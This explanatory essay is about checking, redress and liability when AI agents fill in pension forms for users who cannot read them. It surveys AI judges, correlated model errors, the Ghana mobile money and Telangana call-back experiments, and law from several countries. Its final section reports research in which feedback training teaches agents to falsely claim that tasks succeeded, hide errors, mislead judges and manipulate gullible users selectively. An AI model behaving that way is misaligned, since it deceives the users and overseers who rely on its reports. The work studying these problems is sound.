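A community worker is more likely to know the rules. Health workers in Rajasthan visit about ten households a day, so one of them might also know that the widow's son has been out of work since the harvest. Haqdarshak's field workers, who help families claim benefits, use knowledge of both the rules and the family's circumstances in their work.

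Such workers can be confidently wrong, though. The most active user of ASHABot believed that people should take iron tablets at night after food, but the bot recommended taking them in the morning on an empty stomach. She asked her nurse, who agreed with her, so she kept a belief that the researchers consider incorrect. The second check confirmed an error, presumably because the worker and the nurse had learned the same thing. A human checker can also change a correct entry on a form to a wrong one.

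Most of the other workers, by contrast, tested the bot on questions they could already answer, found it correct and gradually stopped double-checking. When it disagreed with their nurse, they tended to believe the bot, partly because its welcome messages mentioned the state health ministry. Their trust was often reasonable, but a checker who trusts the agent more than herself will rarely object to it.

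A helper's interests matter more when she also certifies the work. The son could gain if the money went to his account, or if the form understated what he sends. The government pays the health workers in Rajasthan by the task, and if it paid them for each completed pension application, they would have a reason to approve doubtful ones, much like American brokers on commission. The American marketplace also has helpers called navigators, who are not allowed to take commissions. A pension scheme could pay its checkers the same fee whether they approve a form or object to it.

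The user also loses some privacy. One of the health workers in Rajasthan wanted to ask the bot about domestic violence but was afraid that someone would trace the question to her and that the woman's family would suffer. Another typed a question about menstruation and then deleted it, because she thought the man who had introduced her to the bot was replying. Both were professionals asking about their work, and a widow may be much more reluctant to let a neighbour see what she owns or a son know that she has savings.

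She can limit this by choosing who checks each entry. Her son might see only the account number, and a clerk in another town only the income category. Requiring a relative's approval would be a mistake, since she may need protection from that relative. Whoever she chooses should look at the passbook or the filed form, because someone who reads only the agent's summary can confirm only that it sounds right.

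### AI systems that judge other agents

An AI system can check an agent's work cheaply and at any time. Developers already use AI judges to decide whether an agent completed a task, mostly for testing and training. These judges have improved quickly but still make many errors.

*AgentRewardBench* (2025) compared judges of web agents with human experts and found that no judge had a precision above 70%. This means at least 30% of the tasks each judge marked as successful had failed. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (November 2026) reported a precision of 77% to 89% for newer language models on part of the AgentRewardBench collection. The models achieved this by being strict, and recognised only 35% to 65% of the tasks that had succeeded.

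In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) built a judge that writes a list of requirements from the user's request, without seeing what the agent did. It then looks for the screenshots most relevant to each requirement and gives them more weight than the agent's claims. They compared it with two older judges, WebVoyager's and WebJudge, on 106 web tasks that outside annotators had marked.

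| Judge and the model it used | Failed tasks it passed | Successful tasks it rejected |
|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 60% | 12% |
| WebVoyager, GPT-5.2 | 28% | 18% |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 40% | 12% |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 26% | 29% |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 8% | 31% |

Giving the older judges a newer model improved them, but the way the new judge handled evidence made a bigger difference. On a second set of 140 tasks, the new judge marked only 1% of failed attempts as successful, but the developers had used that set to improve the judge, so the 8% is a fairer guide.

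The human answers were not perfect either. Annotators changed about 17% of their verdicts after seeing the new judge's reasoning, nearly always because it pointed to a failure they had missed, though some may have just deferred to it. Rosset and colleagues also reviewed 30 tasks that *AgentRewardBench*'s experts had marked as successes and considered 8 of them failures.

Suppose a judge with the error rates in the last row checked 1,000 pension forms, 50 of them wrong. It would let only 4 wrong forms through, but it would also reject about 295 correct ones. A clerk would have to go through about 340 rejected forms to find the 46 that need changing, which is still two-thirds less work than checking all 1,000. If nobody looked at the rejected forms, though, almost a third of the women with a correct application would get no pension.

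#### Whether the judge is independent

These error rates come from tasks such as shopping and searching, where the evidence is on the screen. They are less informative about errors that the judge and the agent would both make.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) describes how a judge model marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have given the same answer itself. The paper reports that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company.

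Asking several judges helps less than one would expect. If *k* judges make errors with an average correlation of ρ, their votes are worth about

*k* / [1 + (*k* − 1) × ρ]

independent votes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.39 among nine AI judges, which makes them worth 2.2. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, or 51 items, where independent judges would have produced fewer than one. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were worth 3.5, and mixing model families or prompts did not remove the shared errors.

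The result most relevant to benefit rules comes from *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). When models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, but voting could not identify which one. If an agent misreads a rule about money from relatives, a panel of other models may well agree with it.

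Giving the checker different evidence seems to help more than using a different model. In *VeriCUA*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran the agent and its checker on the same model, a version of Gemini 3 Flash. The checker never accepts the agent's statement that it has finished as sufficient proof that a requirement is met. It opens the saved files and databases to see what changed. For instance, if the agent reports that it saved a note, the checker reads the stored file, because text on the screen might never have been saved.

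This checker rejected about 80% of false reports of completion. Across three test environments, it passed 5% to 14% of failed tasks, while a judge that relied only on what the agent had recorded passed 15% to 28%. The checker gave no verdict in 18% to 30% of cases, which is useful if a person can decide those cases instead.

So a judge can share the agent's model and still be largely independent when checking whether the agent did what it said. It is not independent when checking whether the agent understood the request or the rule, because a judge that shares the agent's misunderstanding would see nothing wrong with a file that stores the wrong income category. The test environments also gave the judge complete access to the machine. A pension office would have to let the judge read the stored application, which would at least reveal a form that never arrived.

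Whoever checks the income category would need to go back to the recording and transcribe it with different software. They could then compute the category with a fixed program that the office itself had written and tested, so that the check didn't depend on the agent's version of either the widow's words or the rule.

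## Receipts, complaints and liability after the agent has acted

Some mistakes will get past every limit and every checker. The widow then needs redress, which means correction or compensation after a mistake or misconduct. Redress can also prevent mistakes, because a company that expects to pay for them has a reason to avoid them. But both uses depend on somebody finding out what went wrong, and the widow is unlikely to find out herself because she cannot read her own form.

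### Official prices and a complaint line in Ghana

In rural Ghana, people pay cash into their phone accounts and withdraw it at small shops that act as vendors for mobile money companies. The companies set the fees, but customers often can't tell when a vendor overcharges. When researchers asked for the official fees on two transactions, customers were right 48% of the time and vendors 73%.

Annan (2025), in *Misconduct and Reputation under Imperfect Information*, tested whether better-informed customers would make vendors more honest. The experiment covered 130 local markets, each with one vendor and the nearby households. To measure overcharging, the researchers gave trained local residents cash to make ordinary transactions and had them record what the vendor charged, according to Annan's 2021 working paper of the same title. At the start, vendors overcharged on over 22% of transactions,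 while customers believed the share was 59%.

The researchers then assigned the markets at random. In 31 of them, they told customers the official fees. In 32, they gave customers a toll-free number for reporting a vendor, in 35 they did both, and in 32 they did neither. Where they gave information, they visited three times, explained it aloud, left a paper copy and asked people to summarise it. They also told the vendors what their customers now knew.

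J-PAL's *Decreasing Mobile Money Vendor Misconduct through Information Sharing in Ghana* reports that vendors overcharged on 29% of transactions in the comparison markets. In the markets with information, the rate was 21 percentage points (72%) lower, at about 8%. Other vendors in the same localities, whom the researchers had told nothing, also overcharged less, by about 15 points. The complaint line seemed to reduce overcharging more than the prices alone, but the differences between the three versions are too small to be sure.

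Customers also moved about 40% more money through their accounts, so vendors earned roughly as much from mobile money as before, about 14 cedis a day, and sold more groceries too. Vendors therefore lost no income by being honest once customers could recognise honesty.

Annan explains the result by reputation. In a simplified version of the model, a vendor gains by overcharging if

(1 − *q*)·*Y* + *q*·*Y*ᵣ > *p*·*R*

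*Y* is what the vendor keeps from an overcharge, *q* is the chance that the customer reports it, and *Y*ᵣ is the smaller sum the vendor keeps in that case. On the other side, *p* is the chance that customers recognise the overcharge and *R* is the future business the vendor then loses. A price list raises *p* and a complaint line raises *q*. If an overcharge brings in 3 cedis, a customer's future business is worth 20, and there is no complaint line, overcharging pays as long as fewer than 15% of customers would notice. (These sums are invented.)

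Customers' opinions of their vendors became more accurate, which supports this account. Researchers visited the comparison markets too, so vendors were probably not just behaving well for the researchers.

The price-list approach works for any fact with one official answer. An agent's users could learn from such a list what the agent may charge, whether the form is free and how long the office takes to decide. The decision time may be the most useful. If the widow knows that the office answers within 60 days and has heard nothing by day 61, she can tell that something has gone wrong and call the number she was given. But no list can give her the right income category, so she still has almost no chance of noticing an error in it, and that error does not hurt the company's reputation.

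Even a company that cares about its reputation has to find the errors its agent makes when it mishears amounts before it can stop them, whereas a vendor who overcharges deliberately can stop at any time.

### Adding more vendors

*Randomized Entry* (Annan 2024) reports a later experiment with Ghana's two largest mobile money providers in 136 localities, where vendors overcharged on more than 30% of transactions. The researchers recruited one or three local shopkeepers as new vendors in each randomly chosen locality. Misconduct fell by 50%. It was 35% lower among existing vendors than in localities without newcomers, and a further 28% lower among the newcomers. Customer satisfaction rose by 9%, according to IPA's *Increasing Mobile Money Competition Improves Services*.

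One likely reason is that a customer who doesn't know the official fee can still compare what two shops charge for the same transaction. In the earlier experiment, overcharging was initially no lower in markets with more vendors, so the number of shops may matter less than the arrival of a newcomer who needs to win customers.

The widow could compare agents in the same way, by describing her household to two of them and asking each for her income category. If they disagree, she knows that somebody should check. If they agree, she learns much less, because AI models often make the same mistakes about legal rules. Competition could even make things worse if companies win callers with a friendlier voice or a shorter call, since she can judge those but not whether the form is accurate.

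### Goods whose quality the buyer cannot judge

Economists call a product or service a *credence good* if the seller knows better than the buyer what the buyer needs. Car repairs and medical treatment are standard examples. A driver can tell whether the car runs again, but not whether it needed a new gearbox. With some credence goods, the buyer also cannot judge the quality, even afterwards.

The seller can cheat in three ways. *Undertreatment* means doing too little to solve the problem, *overtreatment* means doing more than the problem requires, and *overcharging* means billing for work the seller never did. A company behind an agent could do all three. It could skip the questions about the widow's sewing to save time, sell her a document check she doesn't need, or charge her for a clerk's check that the clerk never did.

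A widow who applies for a pension waits months to learn whether she will be paid, so the application is harder to judge than a car repair, which a driver can check within a day.

Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, tested remedies in a laboratory with 936 participants, who played as buyers and sellers for 16 rounds. Half of the buyers' problems were big and half were small. Buyers earned 10 points if their problem was solved. A treatment that solved any problem cost the seller 6 points, and one that solved only small problems cost 2. If a buyer with a big problem paid 8 points, an honest seller made 2, while a dishonest one who provided the cheaper treatment made 6.

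The researchers varied four conditions:

- With *liability*, the seller had to solve the problem.
- With *verifiability*, the buyer could see which treatment the seller had provided, so the seller had to charge the price for that treatment.
- With *reputation*, buyers could recognise a seller they had dealt with before.
- With *competition*, buyers could choose among several sellers.

The table gives efficiency, the share of the possible gains from trade that buyers and sellers achieved together.

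| | Neither reputation nor competition | Reputation | Competition | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 18% | 27% | 13% | 14% |
| Verifiability | 16% | 30% | 34% | 46% |
| Liability | 84% | 72% | 92% | 96% |
| Liability and verifiability | 81% | 71% | 88% | 93% |

Liability made by far the largest difference. Without it, verifiability, reputation and competition together reached only 46%. In the simplest market with no rule, sellers undertreated 53% of the buyers with a big problem.

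Verifiability worked less well than liability, although in theory it should have worked equally well. A seller who charges 4 points for the small treatment and 8 for the big one makes 2 points either way and has no reason to cheat, so buyers should prefer sellers with such prices. But sellers set prices like these only about 4% of the time. Most set prices that made the small treatment more profitable.

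This result is consistent with the Ghana experiment, where telling customers the prices helped a great deal, because the buyers in the two studies lacked different information. A mobile money customer knows that she wants to withdraw 100 cedis and needs only the right fee. A buyer in the laboratory could see the treatment but not the problem. The widow is like the mobile money customer when an agent charges her a fee. When the agent picks her category, though, she is in the laboratory buyer's position, and a full record of the agent's work would not help her.

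Reputation was also weaker in the laboratory, where buyers knew only how a seller had treated them and could not ask neighbours about the seller, as buyers in a Ghanaian village can.

The main weakness of this evidence is that liability in the laboratory was perfect, because the rules prevented sellers from undertreating anyone. Outside the laboratory, someone has to notice the failure, prove who caused it and get the company to pay. The experiment therefore shows how valuable liability would be if it were always enforced, but not how much a liability law would achieve. Even with perfect liability, sellers overcharged in 75% of the cases where they could.

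### The same market with AI sellers

AI models have since played the same game. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, as the seller. When AI models also played the buyers, no buyer traded unless the seller was liable. Human buyers did trade with AI sellers, but when sellers were not liable, they generally approached AI sellers less often than human ones. The AI sellers also kept more of the gains.

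Erlei then let human sellers hand their decisions to an AI model and choose its goal. Many chose to maximise the total gain for buyer and seller, not just their own profit. When buyers could see the goal, these sellers attracted most of the business, and the market became very efficient even without liability. The improvement disappeared when the goal was hidden.

This suggests that, as a remedy, a company could disclose whether its agent earns a commission or tries to keep calls short. No human middleman can offer this, since nobody can publish a broker's real motives. Buyers in the experiment could rely on the disclosure because the researchers guaranteed it, but the widow would need a regulator to check that the agent follows the goal its company announces.

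In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) used GPT-5.1 for both buyers and sellers. Without liability or verifiability, sellers with no stated goal always planned to provide the cheap treatment but charge the high price. With liability, every buyer again entered the market, while verifiability helped little.

Over 16 rounds, nearly all buyers learned to trade even without liability, but only because prices fell. They looked at the low price and ignored the seller's incentive to cheat. Being able to recognise sellers sometimes made buyers worse off. When sellers were told to pursue their own profit, the buyers in a market earned 55 points in total if they could recognise sellers and 160 if they could not. They would have earned 102 by not trading. Buyers did earn more from recognising sellers when the sellers had no stated goal.

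The models were instructed to play a part in a game and find a strategy, which may have encouraged cheating, so these results do not measure how honest a commercial agent is. The results are better evidence of how the buyers behave. If the widow's own agent chose a form-filling service for her, it might well pick the cheapest one and return to it after bad results.

### Calling people instead of waiting for complaints

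Liability depends on somebody discovering the mistake, and complaint lines are an unreliable way to find out about one. India's subsidised food programme serves hundreds of millions of people and loses about a third of its food before it reaches them, yet it registered only 8,292 complaints between 2012 and 2016.

*Improving Last-Mile Service Delivery Using Phone-Based Monitoring* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021) reports a test of calling people to ask whether they got what they were due. In 2018 the Indian state of Telangana gave cheques to 5.7 million farmers before the monsoon, and local agriculture officers ran the distribution. The state told 122 of the 498 officers, chosen at random, that a call centre would ring at least 100 of their farmers and report the results to the officers and their superiors.

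In those officers' areas, the share of farmers who cashed their cheques was 1.3 percentage points higher than the 83% elsewhere, so 7.8% fewer farmers went unpaid. The share paid before the monsoon rose by 2.4 points from 69%. The calls cost 3.6 cents for each additional dollar that reached a farmer.

The effect came from officers knowing about the calls, not from what farmers said in them. By the time the reports arrived, farmers had cashed 95% of the cheques they would ever cash. The call centre spoke to fewer than 1% of farmers in the monitored areas, but the improvement was about as large for farmers who had no phone number on record and so could not be called. The farmers with the least land gained more than average.

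The effect is modest, partly because the state was already watching the programme closely, and it depended on superiors who cared about the results. But this is one of the few forms of oversight in which the user only has to answer the phone.

#### What a call-back to an agent's users would need

A benefits office or regulator could phone a random sample of people whose forms an agent had filed.

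The company should not choose which cases the office checks. The office should draw the sample from its own records and add callers whose applications never arrived. It can find those callers only if the company has to hand over a list of all calls. Neither the company nor the agent should know in advance which cases the office will check.

The caller should ask the widow questions she can answer. They should ask for the facts that determine her income category, then work out the category themselves and compare it with the form. They could also ask whether she wanted to apply and whether any money has arrived.

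Two calls are needed. The first should come soon after filing, while she still remembers what she said and the office can correct the form. The second should come after the decision date, when she can say whether she was paid.

Call-backs are best made by people, at least at first. In Telangana the call centre tried automated calls and dropped them because they recorded too many answers wrongly. Today's voice agents are much better, but a call-back that uses the same transcription software as the original agent could repeat that agent's mistake.

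The office should visit a few of the farmers it can't reach by phone, because people who share a phone or distrust strangers may also be the people an agent serves worst. Only 61% of the farmers had a listed number, and the call centre completed calls with 48% of those it tried, so it could reach about 29% of all farmers.

The widow may think the office's call is a fraud. To help her trust it, the agent could tell her at the end of the first call that the office might ring and that it will never ask for her PIN.

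The sample need not be large. If an error affects 1% of forms, 300 completed calls have a 95% chance of including at least one case (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). At Telangana's completion rate, the office would have to call about 625 people to complete 300 calls. After finding one case, the office can have the company search its records for other forms with the same fault.

Farmers' answers on the phone matched the bank records in 88.6% of cases. Muralidharan and colleagues consider this accurate enough to decide which officers need prompting, but perhaps not to punish anyone based on one round of calls. A regulator could likewise use the calls to decide where to investigate, and rely on recordings and filed forms to establish what happened.

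### The signer who could not read

Courts have long had to decide whether documents bind signers who could not read them. In *Thoroughgood's case*, from 1584, an English court held that a deed does not bind such a signer if someone read it out to him falsely. Lawyers call this defence *non est factum*, Latin for "it is not my deed". But the deed does bind him if he signed without asking anyone to read it to him.

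English courts have kept the defence of *non est factum* ("it is not my deed") narrow. In *Saunders v Anglia Building Society* (1970), Mrs Gallie did not have her glasses and signed away her house on the word of two men. The House of Lords ruled against her because the document was not radically different from what she thought she was signing. She had meant to give up her rights to the house anyway. According to *Norwich and Peterborough Building Society v Stead* (1993), a signer must also show that they acted responsibly and carefully for someone in their circumstances, even if they are illiterate. Estates Gazette does report a case in which the defence succeeded, for a man who did not understand English and had relied on the people present when he signed.

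The defence would do little for the widow, because it can free people from obligations they did not understand, while she needs a benefit she has not received. She meant to sign a pension application and did sign one, though it had the wrong income category. If a court did cancel the form, she would have no application at all.

Several African countries have laws that fit her case better, because they place duties on the person who writes the document. In Ghana, anyone who writes a document for an illiterate person, paid or unpaid, must read it over to them and explain it correctly, according to the statute reproduced by Ghana Law Finder (2024). In Uganda, the writer must add their own full name and address. By doing so, they vouch that the document follows the person's instructions and that someone read it over and explained it to them, according to a 2020 High Court judgment on ULII, an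 online library of Ugandan law. According to MLHUD's *Protection of Illiterate Customary Land Owners* (2023), a leaflet from the Ugandan lands ministry, "illiterate" includes people who cannot read the language of the document, even if they can read another.

These laws also change who must prove what. According to Ghana Law Finder, a Ghanaian appeal court held that anyone relying on an illiterate person's document must show that the person understood it or that someone read it to them. Under a Nigerian ruling published on NigeriaLII, a court can still accept as evidence a document that doesn't follow the rules, but may not infer from it that the person understood what it said.

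A legislature could apply the same idea to AI agents. The company behind the agent would put its name on each form and would have to prove that the agent read the form to the user correctly, which it could easily do with a recording. As with any read-back, though, the entry itself could still be wrong.

The Ugandan rule also suggests that a receipt should give the name and phone number of the company responsible, the reference number the office issued and the date by which the office should decide. The widow can't read it, but she can ask someone else to read it to her. If she has no paper, she should be able to call the office at any time and hear the details again.

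### American rules on errors with electronic agents

Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that 49 US states have adopted, software can make a contract even if no person reviewed what it did. The official comments treat such software as a tool and hold the person who uses it responsible for the results.

Section 10 of the Act lets individuals cancel some transactions they made by mistake. Suppose a woman means to order one bag of rice through a shop's automated system but enters eleven. She can cancel the order if the system gave her no chance to prevent or correct the error. She must also tell the shop promptly once she learns of the error, follow reasonable instructions for returning the rice, and not have used any of it.

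This helps her less if she sends her own agent to the shop, because the section covers an error that a person makes when dealing with someone else's electronic agent. If her own agent enters eleven, the mistake is not obviously hers, and the shop's system may have worked correctly. She may then have to seek compensation from the company that supplied the agent, whose terms of service probably limit what it owes her.

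A user can also lose the protection when the shop's system asks her to confirm the order. If it asks "Eleven bags, is that right?" and she says yes without understanding, it has still given her a chance to correct the error.

### Indian limits on losses from unauthorised payments

In 2017 the Reserve Bank of India limited how much customers lose when someone takes money from their account without permission. If the bank is at fault, the customer loses nothing, whenever she reports it. If neither she nor the bank is at fault, her loss depends on how quickly she tells the bank after it notifies her of the payment. (The amounts are for a basic savings account. The Reserve Bank proposed revising the rules in early 2026.)

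| When the customer reports the payment | The most she loses on it |
|---|---|
| Within 3 working days | Nothing |
| After 4 to 7 working days | 5,000 rupees |
| Later | Whatever the bank's own policy says |

The bank must prove the customer is liable, and it must credit the money within ten working days of her report, before it finishes investigating. Both rules help a customer who can't prove anything herself and can't wait months for a refund.

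The deadlines, though, start when the bank's message reaches her, and that message is usually a text she cannot read. If her son notices the payment in her passbook four months later, she has long missed them. For her, a deadline should run from the day someone tells her about the payment in a form she can understand. The bank could start it with a phone call.

A customer who causes a loss by sharing her PIN bears the full loss until she reports it. That rule is meant for people who give their PIN to a swindler, but it could also apply to a widow who read her PIN aloud to an agent because she had no other way to pay her bill.

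It is also unclear whether an agent's mistake counts as "unauthorised". If a user gave the agent a mandate to pay up to 1,000 rupees a month and it pays 900 to the wrong company, the bank can say that she authorised it. The liability limits work best against theft and may not cover an honest error within the agent's authority.

### Whom the EU makes responsible for oversight

The European Union's AI Act puts the duty of human oversight on organisations. For AI systems it classes as high-risk, the provider, usually the developer, must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, must assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. Someone who uses AI for private purposes does not count as a deployer, so a widow who uses an agent to apply for her pension would not be its official overseer under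 the Act.

This is the right principle, but it may not apply to her agent. The high-risk list includes systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits, so if the pension office runs an agent that chooses her category, the office probably has to oversee it. The Act may not treat an agent as high-risk if a private company offers it to her only to fill in the form, even though that agent makes the same choice with the same effect.

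The duties are also not yet in force. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, in The National Law Review (2026), reports that an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems on the list and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

The Act does not provide compensation. The EU's new product liability rules cover software in products that go on sale after 9 December 2026, and they can make a developer liable without proof of negligence. But they cover only injury, damaged property and lost data, so they don't cover a pension that never arrives.

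### An honest mistake that surfaces months later

Most of these remedies are designed for cases where someone has done wrong and the victim soon notices. In the widow's case, there may be no wrongdoer, and she may not notice the problem soon. Her pension fails to arrive, and something could have gone wrong at any of several points.

| What went wrong | Who could have prevented it | What would show it |
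|---|---|---|
| The software misheard the amount | The developer, or the company that chose the software | The recording of the call |
| The agent misapplied the income rule | The company that offers the agent | The recording and the form |
| The office's guidance was unclear | The office | Many people making the same mistake |
| The agent never sent the form | The company that offers the agent | No reference number from the office |
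| The office rejected a correct form | The office | The form and the rule |
| She gave the wrong amount herself | Perhaps nobody | The recording |

She cannot work out which row applies, and each organisation can truthfully tell her that one of the others may be to blame. It would be simpler to give her one place to complain, and the best candidate is the organisation that offers her the agent. It chose the software, holds the recording and knows where it sent the form. It could correct the mistake and then recover the cost from the developer.

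There are good arguments against making the organisation that runs the agent pay for every error. A charity that runs a free agent might have to close it, and a company might stop serving callers whose dialect its software transcribes badly. Companies might also add pointless confirmations so that they could blame the caller. A legislature could limit these effects by capping the payments, letting small organisations insure jointly, and giving a caller's "yes" no legal weight if the caller could not have judged whether that was the right answer.

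Even a strict rule will change little if nobody discovers the errors. Suppose that 5% of applications contain a mistake and that each mistake costs the applicant 12,000 rupees, a year's pension, so the average loss is 600 rupees per application. A better check that halved the errors would save applicants 300 rupees on average and cost the company 100 rupees per application, so it would be worth buying.

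| Share of mistakes that someone discovers and proves | What the company saves by buying the check | Does it pay the company to buy it? |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15 rupees | No |
| 20% | 60 rupees | No |
| 50% | 150 rupees | Yes |

With these invented numbers, the company gains from the check only if at least a third of mistakes are discovered. A court could make up for missed cases by ordering higher payments in the few it sees. But at a discovery rate of 5%, it would have to award 20 times the loss, or 240,000 rupees for one honest mistake. Many companies would leave the market instead. It seems better to raise the discovery rate with call-backs.

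Correcting the mistake is often a better remedy than compensation. If the office corrects the form and pays the pension from the date of her first call, the widow gets back most of what she lost, and nobody has to prove negligence. The office needs a reliable record of that date, which the company should have to send at the time of the call. The deadline for requesting a correction should run from when she learns that something is wrong, which may be long after the office sent its letter.

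A different rule is needed when the agent makes the opposite mistake and records too low an income. The applicant may then have received, and spent, two years of pension that she was not entitled to. If the recording proves that she told the truth, the office could stop the payments without treating her as a fraud, and claim the money back from the company whose agent got it wrong. This requires the company to keep the recording for years, which reduces her privacy. She should be able to have it deleted once she knows that this also deletes her best evidence.

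## What an agent learns from users who cannot see its work

At the end of a call, a phone agent may ask the widow to rate it from 1 to 5. She presses 5 because the agent was patient and told her that her application had gone in. If the form never reached the office, her rating is mistaken. If the company then trains the next version of the agent on callers' ratings, her mistake also affects how the agent treats other people.

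### How ratings and approvals become training data

Many developers train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate or compare a model's answers, a second program called a reward model learns to predict their judgments, and the developer adjusts the model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The judges have usually been paid annotators, but users provide ratings continually and for free. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT to its training signals in April 2025.

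Users' actions can also serve as feedback. ZenML reports that the team at Cursor, which makes the coding agent Composer, has discussed learning from whether users accept an edit and whether the code is still there later. According to daily.dev, Cursor now retrains Composer on real users' interactions and releases a new version every five hours.

A phone agent's confirmations could become training data in the same way. Suppose the agent hears 1,500 rupees as 2,500 and reads that back, and the widow says yes out of politeness. The company might then store the recording with "2,500" as the correct transcription. Her yes would approve the wrong entry and train the software to mishear other callers.

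### What partial observability does to training

Ratings from users who cannot see an agent's work can push the agent in a particular direction, rather than only adding noise that averages out over enough users. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) showed why by studying *partial observability*, which here means that the person giving feedback sees only part of what happened. The agent has access to the commands it ran and the errors it met. The evaluator sees a log or a report and rates what she believes happened based on it.

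Let *J* be the true average value of what an agent does, and *J*obs the average value as it appears to the evaluator. The two differ by her mistakes:

*J*obs = *J* + *E*⁺ − *E*⁻

*E*⁺ is the average amount by which the user overestimates the agent's work, and *E*⁻ is the average amount by which she underestimates it. Training on her feedback maximises *J*obs. If the behaviour this favours is not really the best, it has a higher *J*obs but a lower *J* than the best behaviour. Its *E*⁺ − *E*⁻ must therefore be larger, which means that its *E*⁺ is higher, its *E*⁻ is lower, or both.

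Lang and colleagues call the rise in *E*⁺ *deceptive inflation*, in which the agent makes its results look better than they are. They call the fall in *E*⁻ *overjustification*, in which the agent does worse work overall because it spends effort on visible proof that it is working well. For example, a student overjustifies by going through last week's work for a whole weekly meeting, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

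In one example, an agent installs software and can suppress error messages. If the log doesn't mention a package, the user has to guess whether the agent skipped it or hid a failure. A trusting user thinks a hidden failure is unlikely, so she rates that log above one that shows an error, and the agent learns to hide errors. In another example, a successful installation normally leaves no message. A suspicious user assumes the agent skipped it, so the agent learns to print a long log that she would rather not read. A phone agent might do the equivalent by reciting every step to its user for five minutes.

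The theorem assumes that the evaluator's belief depends only on what she observes, and that she tends to prefer whatever has the higher expected value under that belief, with some randomness. It also assumes that she does not know how the agent generally behaves. If she knew this exactly and reasoned perfectly, her feedback would be right on average, because she would discount each "done" by the share of such reports that are false. Finally, the theorem assumes unlimited feedback, and it describes what behaviour training favours, not how quickly a real agent learns it.

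Lang and colleagues also leave out the case where the agent itself tells the evaluator what happened. Their evaluator has a log, though the agent can tamper with it. The widow has only what the agent tells her, so their result is optimistic for her.

### A failed submission, reported honestly or not

Suppose the pension office's website rejects the widow's form. The agent can tell her so, or it can say "done". Users then rate the call from 1 to 5. (The ratings are invented.)

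| | Agent reports the failure | Agent says "done" |
|---|---|---|
| User who can check | 2 | 1 |
| User who cannot check | 2 | 5 |

Users dislike hearing that the form failed, so they all rate an honest report 2. They rate a false report of "done" 1 if they catch it and 5 if they believe it. If *s* is the share of users who cannot check, the average rating is 2 for an honest report and 1 + 4*s* for a false one.

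| Share who cannot check | Average for reporting the failure | Average for "done" |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 10% | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| 25% | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| 90% | 2.0 | 4.6 |

The false report gets better ratings once more than a quarter of users cannot check it. If users valued honesty enough to give an honest report a 3, the threshold would be half.

The timing of the rating matters as much as who gives it. A literate user could look up her application on the office's website the following week, but not in the last ten seconds of the call. If the agent asks for a rating in those ten seconds, hardly anyone can check its work first, so the example is close to the bottom row of the table for all its users.

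The users who cannot check also give the agent no reason to submit the form, because they rate "done" a 5 whether or not the form arrived. If the widow has heard from a neighbour that the agent makes things up, she may rate every "done" a 2, and then the agent gains nothing by lying to her or by telling her truthfully that the form went through.

The table assumes that the agent treats all users alike. An agent that can tell them apart does better by being honest with those who can check its work and saying "done" to the rest. If 10% of users cannot check, this strategy averages 2.3, compared with 2.0 for honesty towards everyone. The strategy does better however small that group is, so being in a small minority does not protect the widow.

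### Experiments with simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) found this kind of selective behaviour in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained a small open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models.

In one task, similar to the pension example, the agent tried to book a ticket and got an error that the user could not see. Users tended to give bad feedback when the agent mentioned the error. During training, the agent learned to claim that it had made the booking, to talk the user out of the trip, or to keep asking for details as if nothing had happened.

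In another task, the model acted as a therapist. Only 2% of the simulated users rewarded it for encouraging harmful habits, such as drug use, and their descriptions implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage these users and give everyone else appropriate advice. It did this even when the descriptions did not say outright that the users were gullible. The training did not change its scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

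The obvious fixes worked poorly. When another model removed harmful conversations from the training data, the booking agent stopped lying about its bookings but learned to discourage people from travelling, which is harder to detect. Adding standard safety data, up to three-quarters of the total, improved the model's scores on safety tests but did little to reduce the harm in the therapy task.

The researchers instructed the simulated users to give bad feedback, so the experiments show what a model learns from such feedback, not how common it is. The 2% also differed from the other users in character, whereas in the booking task no user could see the error. Williams and colleagues therefore did not test an agent that lies only to people who cannot check. What they did test seems close to that, though, because an agent can probably infer a good deal about whether a caller will look up a receipt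 number from her language, hesitations and questions.

### An experiment with human judges, and its flaws

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training models to score well with stand-ins for human judgment misleads real people. One model answered questions about long stories and argued for its answers, and another wrote programs. After the training, thirty-five experienced readers judged the answers, with three minutes for each, and ten students with programming experience judged the programs, with ten minutes for each.

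| | Approval rose by | Wrong work approved, before training | Wrong work approved, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions, reward model trained for the task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

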